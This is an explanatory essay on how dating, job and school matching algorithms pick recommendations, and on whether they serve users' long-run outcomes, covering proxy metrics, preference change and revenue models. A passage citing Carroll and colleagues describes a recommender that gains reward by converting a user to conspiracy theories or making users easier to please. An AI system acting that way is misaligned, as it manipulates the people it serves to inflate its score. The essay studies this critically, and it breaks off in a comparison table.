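# Aligning dating, job and school matching algorithms with users' long-run outcomes

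## How matching platforms choose whom to show to whom

A matching platform is a service that proposes or assigns pairings in which both sides matter, such as two daters, a worker and an employer, or a pupil and a school. Dating apps and job sites mostly show users a list of people or vacancies and leave the rest to the two parties. In many cities, school authorities collect ranked lists from families and assign each child a place. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 survey in which 30% of US adults had looked for a partner through a platform.

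A partner, an employer or a school can shape a person's life for decades. Long-run outcomes are how people's lives go years after a match, such as whether a couple stays together, what a worker earns, how far a pupil gets in education, and how satisfied each of them is. Engineers build or train matching software to maximise a quantity called its objective. They have to be able to measure this quantity soon enough to use it, which in practice usually means within days or weeks. Whether maximising the objective also improves long-run outcomes depends a good deal on how the software works.

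### Why people are harder to recommend than films

A film service only has to predict how much a viewer will like each title, and can then show the highest-ranked ones. The viewer alone decides whether to watch. A million households can watch the same film on the same evening, and a viewer who enjoyed it will probably come back for another.

People recommended on a matching platform can decline the match. Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, a survey of the field, count a recommendation as successful only if both parties respond positively. An algorithm that scores a pairing by the chance that both sides will accept it is called a reciprocal recommender. Suggesting whom to follow on Twitter doesn't qualify, because the person followed doesn't have to do anything. In job search, the two sides also look for different things. *A Best-of-Both Approach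 to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations* (2024) gives the example of a job seeker who wants work that fits her skills and ambitions, and an employer who wants certain qualifications and a cultural fit.

People also have limited time, and employers have limited vacancies. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) points out that a few "super stars" on dating services receive a large share of all likes, more than they can look through. So each recommendation uses some of this limited capacity. For example, showing a popular woman to a hundredth man leaves her with a little less attention for the other ninety-nine.

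Palomares and colleagues note that in some settings, two people who agree to connect are no longer available to anyone else and may no longer need the system. Economists build this into their models of these markets. In Kanoria and Saban's model in *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, for example, a matched pair leaves immediately.

Their model also assumes that the platform knows only part of what a match is worth to a user. The value to person *i* of a match with person *j* is *q* + *u*, where *q* is *j*'s general quality and *u* is *i*'s private taste for *j* in particular. The platform can see *q*, but only *i* can discover *u*, by spending some effort on looking. Immorlica and colleagues similarly assume that part of a couple's compatibility comes to light only when the two meet. This missing information is one reason why dating and job platforms suggest matches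 instead of deciding them. It also means that a platform has to infer taste from behaviour.

### From profile to ranked list

*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes the working system of CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had over 1.5 million users. CoupLink is a good example because the paper describes its process as entirely standard.

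The service starts with what users entered at registration and logs of what they have done since. Tapple, the larger Japanese app that Tomita and colleagues work on, logs whether a user shown a candidate answers "like" or "nope", and whether a candidate who receives a like answers "thank" or "sorry". CoupLink's system first discards pairs that fail basic conditions on distance and age.

CoupLink uses four models to estimate the probability that a man will open the recommendation feature tomorrow, that he will like a given woman if he does, that she will log in during the next seven days, and that she will return his like if she sees it. (Both sexes can send the first like, but in practice men mostly do.) One way to grade such a model is to measure how often it gives a higher probability to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing would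 score 0.5. CoupLink's models score from 0.916, for the man opening the feature, down to 0.800, for the returned like. Matching differs from recommending films because it needs the second person's consent, and that consent is the hardest of the four events to predict.

The system then has to turn two people's predicted preferences into one number. A common choice is to multiply them:

score(*i*, *j*) = p(*i* accepts *j*) × p(*j* accepts *i*)

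If the second probability is the chance that *j* accepts given that *i* has accepted, the product is the chance that both accept. CoupLink also multiplies by the two login probabilities, so people who seldom open the app rank lower on other people's lists, even if they are well liked.

Take an invented user, Mia, and three men the app could show her.

| Candidate | Chance Mia accepts him | Chance he accepts Mia | Product | Simple average |
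|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Raj | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Leo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Mia likes Tom best by a wide margin, so a recommender of the kind used for films would put him first. Ranking by the product puts him last, because he would almost certainly turn her down. The last column shows an alternative, since the product is not the only rule in use. Tomita and colleagues list arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, among others. A simple average still ranks Tom first, because a very high number on one side makes up for a very low one on the other. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers and gives the same order here as the product.

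The platform then ranks the options and shows them to users. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, sets out the usual model with a job site as the example. A candidate looks at the *k*-th employer on the list with a probability that falls as *k* rises, often taken to be 1/*k*, and then applies with some predicted probability. The employer then gets a ranked list of applicants and goes through the same two steps. With 1/*k*, moving an employer from first place to fourth cuts the chance of an application to a quarter of what it was, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The expected number of matches is the sum of the match probabilities over every pair of candidate and employer, and Tomita gives it as the typical platform's main objective.

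Finally, the system logs each response and the models train on the enlarged log, which CoupLink does daily. The log can be somewhat misleading because the two sides rarely act at the same time. *Online Reciprocal Recommendation with Theoretical Performance Guarantees* (2018) describes the interaction as "staged": the system recommends a user to the other side only after that user has given a verdict. *Photos Are All You Need for Reciprocal Recommendation in Online Dating* (2021), which uses data from a service with several million users, counts every unreturned like as a dislike, although some recipients had presumably lost interest in the app rather than in the sender. The log also partly reflects the platform's own choices. Sekiya and colleagues observe that changing who appears to whom changes who gets attention, and so who looks responsive in the data.

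### The label decides what the system learns

Engineers choose which event the models should predict, called the training label. This choice matters a great deal, and these steps don't determine it.

Sekiya and colleagues simulated different ranking rules using CoupLink's live predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in the region around Tokyo. Ranking women only by how likely each man was to like them produced 5.384 likes per man and 0.0401 mutual likes. Ranking by the full product produced fewer likes, 3.693, but about three times as many mutual likes, 0.1231. They call a mutual like a "date", although the two people haven't met at that point. Choosing the rule that produced the most likes would therefore have given users fewer matches.

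*Online Dating Recommendations* (2014) used data from the dating site Baihe and counted a reply as success. It found that ranking by both sides' preferences multiplied together worked better than ranking by the sender's alone. The test could choose only among messages people had already decided to send, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when the ranking decides whom they see.

Mutual likes are also a flawed measure, because one woman can collect a dozen in a day. To discount the extra likes, Sekiya and colleagues assume that each woman pursues one of the day's mutual likes at random. If her expected number is μ, each counts as (1 − e^(−μ))/μ, or about a third when μ is 3. They then tried a rule adapted from deferred acceptance, a procedure better known from school admissions. It goes through all the pairs from the highest score down and stops showing a woman once her expected mutual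 likes for the day reach 1.5. Total mutual likes fell to 0.0928 per man, but the discounted count rose from 0.0579 to 0.0623, so the best rule again depended on the measure.

They also tested the cap on real users in the Tokyo region for two weeks in January 2026, using the regions around Osaka and Nagoya for comparison. Women in the Tokyo region received more likes, but the change in mutual likes was too small to distinguish from zero, and messaging fell slightly. The discounted count improved clearly only after they excluded the busiest 0.1% of cases, which are the ones the cap was meant to act on. They describe their standard errors as only suggestive, since they had just two areas to compare. I think the trial is good evidence that the cap spreads attention around, but very little evidence about later outcomes, because it followed users for only two weeks after each recommendation.

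"Expected matches" is a total for the whole market, and using that total is itself a choice. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, find that maximising it can leave some users with much worse chances of being recommended than others. Tomita also notes that the best list for the market may send a job seeker towards less attractive employers to keep the popular ones free for other people.

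Dating platforms have less data on what happens after a mutual like. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) examined about two million conversations on a mobile dating app. Only about half of the first messages got an answer. Most of the conversations that got going led to an exchange of phone numbers within the first 20 messages. The pair can then talk elsewhere, so the app may stop collecting data on them at about the time a relationship might begin.

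A later label could change which of Mia's three candidates comes first. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that a mutual like has a 2% chance of growing into a lasting relationship with Tom, 1% with Raj and 4% with Leo. Multiplying these by the chances of a mutual like gives 0.0018 for Tom, 0.0020 for Raj and 0.0048 for Leo. A system trained on likes would show her Tom first, one trained on mutual likes would show her Raj, and one trained on lasting relationships would show her Leo. Training on replies or first meetings could produce yet another order. But if every mutual like had the same chance of lasting, ranking by mutual likes and ranking by lasting relationships would give the same order, and the early label would do no harm. The harm therefore depends on how much that chance varies between couples, which has to be measured from real data.

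A proxy metric is a quickly measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. One legitimate reason to use a proxy is that it provides more data. In the simulation above, ranking by the product yielded about 30 likes for every mutual like, so a model trained on likes has far more to learn from than one trained on mutual likes. Lasting relationships are rarer still and take years to confirm. The most common proxies measure engagement, meaning activity on the platform such as swipes, clicks, messages or time spent. Tinder's recent "sparks" metric counts conversations of at least six back-and-forth exchanges, a somewhat later sign of engagement. Umoh's *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* describes it as a companywide measure of success. Retention, by contrast, is the share of users who stay active, or keep paying, from one period to the next. CoupLink treats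 a user's chance of getting at least one mutual like as one of its most important indicators, partly because it affects retention.

None of these is match quality, meaning how well a pairing serves the people in it rather than how quickly it formed. In theory a platform could aim for that directly. Immorlica and colleagues design a platform to maximise the total value of matches rather than their number, but they assume advance knowledge of how much each type of person tends to value every other type. A real service would have to infer this from likes and messages.

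### Three cases compared

Dating apps, job platforms and school assignment differ in who pays and in how they learn people's preferences, and both affect whom they match. Dating apps depend heavily on subscribers. Tinder had 8.5 million paying users in the second quarter of 2026, according to Umoh, and Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) lists premium subscriptions among the industry's current bets. On job platforms, employers usually pay and job seekers search for free. School assignment has no paying customer. It also has little of the pipeline described above, because families state their preferences directly and nobody needs to predict them from clicks.

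| | Dating apps | Job platforms | School assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Users, through subscriptions and extras | Mostly employers | Taxpayers |
| What the algorithm optimises | Likes, mutual likes or conversations | Applications or expected matches | Families' stated rankings, within priorities and places |
| What ends the user's search | A relationship, or giving up | A hire, or giving up | The assignment itself, on a fixed date |
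| First measurable result | Minutes to days | Days to weeks | The day of assignment |
| When a good outcome can be seen | Years, for a stable relationship | Months for staying in the job, years for earnings | A year or more for test results, a decade or more for adult earnings |

In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, people leave the market either with a partner or, after some "life event", without one. A dating app often can't tell which happened, because in both cases its log shows only that the user stopped logging in. A school authority, by contrast, knows which pupils have a place.

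## Which long-run outcomes should count

Even if a dating app could follow its users for twenty years, its engineers would still have to decide which lives had gone well. They could use what users ask for now, what users do on the platform, results that researchers can measure years later (separation, earnings, degrees, health), or users' own judgement when they look back. For many people all four measures agree. They disagree for a dater who wants no lasting relationship, a graduate who prefers meaningful work to high pay, or a couple who stay together unhappily.

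### What users ask for now

If a dater ticks "nothing serious", an app that counted only lasting relationships as successes would still rank people who want commitment above the people she asked to meet, supposedly for her own good. That seems plainly wrong, and it is a strong argument for counting the outcomes users ask for.

But people don't always ask for what they expect to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 US medical students who had just ranked their preferred hospital training posts for a central scheme that matches students to hospitals. The students also predicted how each post would affect their well-being. Their rankings and their predictions implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige. The students may have cared about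 things other than happiness, in which case their submitted rankings are the better guide, or they may have ranked badly. The survey can't settle which, partly because the predictions may themselves be wrong.

What people say they want also depends on how and when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many preferences on the spot. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference before. So although the dater's request for "nothing serious" deserves respect, it may soon change.

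### What users do on the platform

Platforms that infer what people want from what they do rely on an assumption economists call revealed preference. That assumption fails for a dater who opens the app planning to spend ten minutes, swipes until one in the morning and wishes he hadn't.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

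The user sees one item after another. Each is worth *v* on average to system 2 and costs *W*, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Once system 2 loses interest, further items are worth nothing, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip system 1. Each item grips system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". The worthwhile part of a session therefore lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items:

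expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 anticipates the overrun, so the user stays away altogether if the net value would be negative. The table illustrates this using invented numbers, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
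| Holds real interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement, from 10 to 14 items, whether the user had gained or lost. If it kept raising *p*, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, at which point the user gets nothing out of them, and then he would quit abruptly. But Kleinberg and colleagues also work through a case in which moreish items are more valuable to system 2 too, and engagement and welfare can then rise together up to a point.

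The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, not to make a profit, and it harms them by misjudging what they want. But the model was built for media feeds, where the value comes from the items themselves. On a dating app, most of the value comes from a partner the user may eventually meet, so time spent swiping is probably an even poorer guide to welfare.

Measuring behaviour over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that designers of recommendation systems moved from clicks towards "long-term value", but mostly measured it by long-term retention or sustained engagement. The dater who swipes until one in the morning could do so for years and score well on both measures.

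### Results years later

Researchers can count separations, but a dating service that aimed to minimize them would count unhappy couples who stay together as successes. Hawkins and Booth (2005), in *Unhappily Ever After*, found that people who stayed in unhappy marriages were less happy than those who divorced and remarried. They also had lower life satisfaction, self-esteem and overall health than those who divorced and stayed single. By contrast, *Does Divorce Make People Happy*, a report from the Institute for American Values, found that unhappy spouses who divorced were on average no happier than those who stayed, even if they had remarried.

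The two studies probably disagree partly because they compare different people. Hawkins and Booth looked at marriages that stayed bad for a long time. The Institute's report started with spouses who were unhappy at a single point in time, and some of their marriages may have recovered. Someone deciding whether to leave can't know whether her marriage will recover or stay bad.

Neither study assigned divorces at random, but *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) came closer by having people who were struggling with a decision toss a coin. On important matters, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, those whose coin came up for change were more likely to make it. Six months later, they were happier and more satisfied with their decision than those whose coin came up for staying. These people were already undecided, so the result doesn't apply to couples in general, but it is good evidence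 against counting every separation or resignation as a failure.

Two partners can also have different outcomes, so a service would have to ask both. The Institute's report found that when one spouse was unhappy, the other often was not.

Similarly, if the graduate turned down a bank job to teach, a job platform that judged matches by pay would count her choice as a mistake. Measured results are more useful for checking whether people got what they wanted, such as whether the teacher is still teaching, or whether a couple who hoped to stay together are still together and glad of it.

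### When the match changes the judge

Asking people later seems to avoid this problem, because the graduate can say for herself whether the trade was worth it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

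Long-run outcomes are hard to judge because a job or a marriage can change what a person values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives love as an example. Each step, such as a first coffee or a first dinner, changes very little, but after decades together people may want things they could not have imagined wanting.

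Suppose a job site steers the graduate into the bank. Ten years later she has come to value money and status, and she is glad she went. If the site had steered her towards teaching, she might have been just as glad. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a more troubling case, in which the government nudges a man into adopting a child although he prefers to remain childless. He bonds with the child and is delighted that he was nudged. The nudge passes the test only because it changed his values, and he would have objected beforehand. Requiring his approval both before and after would rule this case out, but Pettigrew argues that the amended test fails in other cases. Pettigrew prefers to add up the values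 of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. Paul replies that this treats a future self like a third party, and that it may be impossible to compare how strongly two such different selves want things.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem mathematically. It uses θ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, such as their beliefs, tastes and mood, and R_θ for the score that person would give an outcome. A system's actions can change θ, so its designers have to choose which version of the person's scores to use.

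In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates seeing them and scores it at −100, but a single exposure converts him, and he scores it at +100 from then on.

| Whose score counts | Closest standard | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | What users ask for now | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at each moment | What users do on the platform | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
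| Bob as he is at the end | Users' later judgement | Converts him even if it plans one step ahead |

Judging outcomes by the preferences a user started with fails in some cases, though it looks safest in Bob's. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there even though he was miserable.

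Planning further ahead doesn't reliably help either. In the second row of the table, a longer horizon makes converting Bob worthwhile because it gives the system more time to collect the +100s. A dating system that planned ten years ahead could, in principle, score higher by making users easier to please than by finding them better partners. But a system with a short horizon ignores delayed harm, such as the gradual loss of users' trust from clickbait. These toy examples show that such failures are possible, but not how often real platforms produce them.

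Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. In many settings, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. They also point out that the same influence can seem welcome when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. A dater who wanted nothing serious and then falls in love has changed in the same way as Bob, but few people would want an app to prevent it.

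### The paternalism objection

If a platform overrides a user's request because it expects her to be better off, it is deciding what is good for her. The usual defence is that the platform only gives people what they would choose if they reasoned without mistakes. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, replies that behavioural economics has found no stable inner ranking of options that anyone could recover.

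The objection is stronger for life-changing choices. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi imagines that Siavash is thinking of leaving a high-paying city job to become a school teacher, and that a friend is considering whether to try to stop him. The friend can't know what teaching will be like for him or what he will come to care about. Akhlaghi argues that Siavash has a moral right to find out for himself who he will become, and that even rational persuasion can interfere with it. The right can be outweighed, for example when someone would seriously harm others. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025) accept a point behind the argument but think the new right obscures it.

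The charge of paternalism is stronger for some choices than for others. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates cases where people already have clear preferences, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where the nudge itself shapes what they end up preferring. A filter for people who want children serves a clear preference, and a limit on late-night swiping helps with self-control. Neither seems very paternalistic if the user wants it. The charge is stronger when an algorithm chooses whom a user is likely to marry, since that choice may shape what she ends up preferring.

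One reply is to let users set the goal. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour can't reveal second-order preferences (what people want to want), so a system that respected these preferences could hardly avoid asking users about them. Akhlaghi also allows that interference may be easier to justify when the person has asked for it. A weaker reply is that a platform can't avoid influencing people, because it has to put someone at the top of the list, which is true but doesn't justify any particular order.

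Asking users once what they want may not be enough if the algorithm keeps learning from their behaviour. *Compass* (2026) presents a browser extension that asks people what they want while they scroll through YouTube's short videos, then simulates viewing behaviour to steer the feed towards their answers. A simpler option might be a button for rejecting tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' work with a model in which users can train an engagement-maximising algorithm by refusing such items, but only if they look far enough ahead. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject something, greatly reduces the foresight they need. On a dating app, the button might read "attractive, but not what I'm looking for".

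Platforms could also give people information without changing the ranking. A job site could tell the graduate how satisfied former teachers and former bankers were after ten years. But these averages help her only if she resembles those teachers and bankers, and with a life-changing choice she may not know whether she does. She may also reasonably ignore the averages. In an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people imagined choosing between a partner who matched them better "on paper" and one who felt right. They strongly preferred the one who felt right, even though the experimenters had told them to assume the matching method was accurate.

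Letting users opt in to goals seems the most defensible of these options, provided they can change those goals easily and the platform later checks whether they are glad of the result. This doesn't settle what to do when a match changes someone's values, but it at least prevents the platform from secretly choosing the new values.

### When one user's gain is another's loss

The outcomes discussed so far concern one person at a time. But if Siavash gets a teaching post, another applicant doesn't. Displacement occurs when one user gains from a match at the expense of another who would otherwise have had it.

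Suppose twenty equally good applicants compete for ten jobs, and a platform gives ten of them a better recommendation tool. Without the tool, each group of ten would get five jobs. With it, the users get seven and the others get three. Comparing the groups suggests that the tool produces four extra hires for every ten users, but there are still only ten hires, and the tool has just shifted two of them from the others to the users. If all twenty applicants had the tool, each group would get five jobs again.

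Displacement is often partial, and experiments with job seekers have tried to measure how large it is. A tool can fill a vacancy that would otherwise have stayed empty, or move two people into jobs that suit them both better. A dater who loses out to a rival may soon meet someone else. When the number of school places is fixed, giving a place to one child instead of another raises the total benefit only if the first child gains more than the second loses. A platform that adds up only its own users' gains overstates its benefit to the whole market whenever some of those gains are offset by losses to people it didn't count.

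## When a platform earns more from a longer search

A dating company that knew exactly which couples would last could still lose money by introducing them, because couples who stay together stop paying. Planet Money (2024) calls this the "dating app paradox". In some economic models of it, the most profitable algorithm keeps people searching or pairs them badly, while in another it pairs them as well as possible. The difference seems to depend mostly on what the company can charge.

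### How slower matching can raise revenue

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a monopoly platform that earns money from every active user in every period. Each period β new users arrive, and each user drops out with probability δ, for example after meeting someone offline. The rest pay a fee or look at advertisements, and the platform recommends one partner to each of them. With probability α both people accept, and they leave the platform together.

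The number of searchers, *f*, settles at the level where departures equal arrivals, which economists call a steady state. Each period δ*f* people drop out and (1 − δ)α*f* leave in couples, so β = *f* × (δ + (1 − δ)α). Rearranging gives:

*f* = β / (δ + (1 − δ)α)

Suppose 100 people arrive each month, 10% of users drop out each month, and each active user pays $10.

| Monthly chance of a match (α) | Searchers | Monthly revenue | Users who ever find a match |
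|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $900 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 182 | $1,636 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 357 | $3,214 | 64% |

In every row, 100 people arrive each month. The company earns over three times as much in the last row because the average user stays for about 3.6 months instead of one. The delay also causes more people to give up before they find anyone.

Nobody would knowingly join an app that never matches anybody, although by the formula alone that policy would be best for the platform, giving it 1,000 searchers and $9,000 a month. In Gieselmann's model, people join only if they expect to do at least as well as without the platform. If a match is worth *v* dollars to a user whose alternative is worth nothing, the fee can't exceed α*v*. With a $10 fee and α = 0.2, a match has to be worth at least $50.

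This condition also means a company with a better service can charge more. Suppose a match is worth $50 and the company can charge as much as users are willing to pay. With α = 0.2 it can charge $10 a month and earns $3,214, as before. With α = 1 it can charge $50 and earns $4,500. Fast matching is now more profitable because more people find a partner and the company collects the full value of each match. Slow matching is more profitable only if something keeps the fee for a fast match below about $36.

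### Recommending people who will say no

Gieselmann assumes that the platform recommends someone to every user in every period if there are enough people on the other side. The platform therefore can't slow the search by withholding recommendations, but it can recommend people who will turn the user down.

In her model, everyone agrees on who is more desirable, and the platform knows each person's rank. Each partner's benefit is the product of the two ranks. If high-ranked people count as 2 and low-ranked people as 1, each partner gets 4 in a high-ranked couple, 2 in a mixed couple and 1 in a low-ranked couple. One high-ranked couple and one low-ranked couple therefore produce 10 in total, while two mixed couples produce 8. Assortative matching, which pairs people of similar rank, gives the highest total. It also ends everyone's search after one period.

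Gieselmann finds that a platform that can charge each type of user as much as it likes earns the most from assortative matching, collecting the full value of the match in a single payment. If a price ceiling stops it from charging some higher-ranked type enough, it can earn more by occasionally showing those users the lowest-ranked people, whom they reject. Her example of such a ceiling is Apple's App Store, which caps in-app purchases at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge over ten times as much. Users may also be reluctant to pay a large sum online at once.

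Charging everyone the same price has a similar effect. Dating subscribers on the same tier pay the same amount, and employers often pay a standard price per click for job advertisements. A platform that charges two types of user a single fee never uses assortative matching if serving both types is profitable.

Suppose the ranks are again 2 and 1, δ is 0.1, the fee is 0.5 per period, and about 60 high-ranked users arrive for every 100 low-ranked ones. Under the most profitable rule, the platform shows high-ranked users someone of their own rank only 36% of the time, and low-ranked users 50% of the time. The remaining recommendations pair a high-ranked user with a low-ranked one, and the high-ranked user always says no. These percentages leave high-ranked users just willing to keep waiting and low-ranked users just willing to join. Every couple that forms is still well matched, but the average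 search takes about twice as long as it would under assortative matching, so the platform collects about twice as much in fees. An algorithm that ranked pairs by the product of the two people's chances of accepting would put these mixed pairs last.

If somewhat more high-ranked users arrive, the platform earns more by creating some real mismatches. It makes high-ranked users indifferent between waiting and settling, and some of them settle. This gives low-ranked users a real chance of a better partner, so they are willing to search for longer.

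Advertising can also make delay profitable. Gieselmann assumes that doubling the annoyance to users less than doubles the revenue from advertisers. Under assortative matching, the platform would have to fit all its advertisements into one period. It earns more by spreading them over a longer search, unless users drop out too quickly for other reasons. She also shows that a platform free to charge personalised fees might still choose advertising if the ads bring in enough money per unit of annoyance.

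Overconfident users do worst in her model. They are low-ranked people who believe they are high-ranked and never learn otherwise. They turn down people of their own rank, but the people they want reject them.

With the same ranks and dropout rate, the platform could charge high-ranked users 4 and match them at once. But at that price even an overconfident user would settle, because waiting for a better partner isn't worth the fee. Cutting the fee to about 1.8 makes waiting look worthwhile to him. High-ranked users still find each other immediately, and so do realistic low-ranked users, who pay a separate fee. The overconfident user pays for nine periods on average, or 16 in total, and then drops out without a partner. A partner of his own rank would have been worth 1 to him. The platform earns less from high-ranked users at the lower fee, so the scheme raises profit only if enough users are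 overconfident. Gieselmann cites studies in which unemployed people overestimated how quickly they would find work and didn't lower their expectations enough as time passed.

Better data doesn't solve these problems, because a platform can use it either to find a user a good partner or to pick someone who will say no. A platform that knew nothing about its users could only match them at random, and Gieselmann shows that knowing their ranks almost always raises profit.

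### Couples who break up and come back

Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, study a platform that gets its income from couples who return to it, whereas couples in Gieselmann's model never return.

Users in the model differ in taste rather than rank. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and two people fit better the closer their points are. The platform knows only whether two people are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces only those who are. A new couple leaves the platform and gradually learns how good the fit is. They split up if the distance between them turns out to be more than they will accept. New users join free, but anyone who returns after a break-up pays a fee.

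If a share γ of couples stay together, the average user goes through 1/γ − 1 break-ups before finding a lasting partner. The platform therefore earns (1/γ − 1) times its fee from each user. With a $30 fee, it earns $90 per user if a quarter of couples last, but only $30 if half do.

Antler and colleagues then ask which improvements would raise this profit. Faster introductions would, because they make it more attractive to go back and try again. Users become choosier, but the introductions are no better than before, so more couples split up.

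Better information about fit also makes users choosier, but it lets the platform rule out the worst pairs before they meet. Suppose the platform introduces people up to 10 units apart, and couples stay together if they are within 5. Half of all couples last, and the average user pays once. With better information, the platform can limit introductions to 6 units, and users respond by accepting only partners within 4. Two-thirds of couples then last, and the average user pays half as often. These numbers are invented, but Antler and colleagues prove that better information always raises the share of couples who last and lowers profit. The platform therefore has no reason to pay for better predictions of compatibility, or even to use all the information it already has.

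Gieselmann's platform can gain from a slow search, while the platform in this model gains from a quick search that often ends in a break-up. Users benefit from both faster introductions and better information. If they are patient enough, the platform also lowers its fee in response to either improvement. In that case, the platform also gains from faster introductions, but not from better information.

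Yue Wu, Kaifu Zhang and Paddy Padmanabhan published a related model in 2018, which Wu and Padmanabhan summarise in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* They add network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Each successful match removes subscribers, which makes the service less useful to those who remain. In their model, stronger network effects therefore give a company more reason to hold back its matching technology.

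In this model, by contrast, patience works against users. People in a hurry to find a partner will pay much more for a service that finds one quickly. People who are happy to wait stick with a cheaper, less effective service, so companies have less reason to improve, especially when they compete with each other.

Wu and Padmanabhan stress that they aren't accusing companies of deliberately providing bad technology. But they report a conversation with a senior recruiting executive who complained that his firm's software satisfied clients faster than his sales team could replace them. The firm then experimented with less effective technology. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that real managers can notice the incentive in the models.

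### A platform with no reason to mismatch people

In *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, Wittbrodt (2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. He also models a revenue-maximising monopoly with high-ranked and low-ranked users, and assumes that pairing users of the same rank produces the most value. But his platform doesn't know anyone's rank, so it offers a menu of tiers, each with a price and a mix of people to meet, and users pick one. He proves that under the most profitable menu, everyone on the platform meets only people of their own rank, and every meeting leads to a match.

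This is surprising, because companies that sell several tiers often have a reason to make the cheap one worse. An airline, for example, may keep economy class uncomfortable so that business travellers don't buy it. Wittbrodt's platform faces the same problem, because high-ranked users may pose as low-ranked ones to save money. To prevent this, it has to give high-ranked users a discount on the expensive tier.

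A platform that makes its cheap tier worse by mismatching users has to put more high-ranked people in it, since those are the wrong partners for low-ranked users. High-ranked users gain the most from meeting each other, so the cheap tier would tempt them more than before. The platform would then earn less, both because it would have to offer them a bigger discount and because the worse matches would leave it less value to charge for.

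The platform can't avoid this by filling the cheap tier with low-ranked users and changing nothing else. Each meeting involves two users, so changing whom low-ranked users meet also changes whom high-ranked users meet.

Wittbrodt gets the same result when only unmatched users pay, the case in which a platform would seem to gain most from delay. A fee for searching makes people more willing to accept a partner. The platform still doesn't prolong the search, partly because, as in the $50 example above, a company that can raise its fee when it matches people better doesn't need to make money from delay.

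The result has important limits. The platform may exclude low-ranked users, typically when high-ranked users are common or when matches between two low-ranked people produce little. Wittbrodt also considers a platform that controls how often people meet as well as whom they meet. Such a platform may give the cheap tier fewer meetings, which makes that tier less tempting to high-ranked users without changing the expensive one. Low-ranked users still get suitable partners but wait longer for them.

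Finally, the proof requires low-ranked users to be willing to accept each other. If they hold out for someone better, mismatch can be profitable. It can even benefit users overall, because the low-ranked users who hold out remain available to high-ranked ones.

The main assumptions of the three models are easier to compare side by side.

| | Gieselmann | Antler and colleagues | Wittbrodt |
|---|---|---|---|
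| What the platform knows | Every user's rank | Whether two people's tastes are fairly close | Only which tier users choose |
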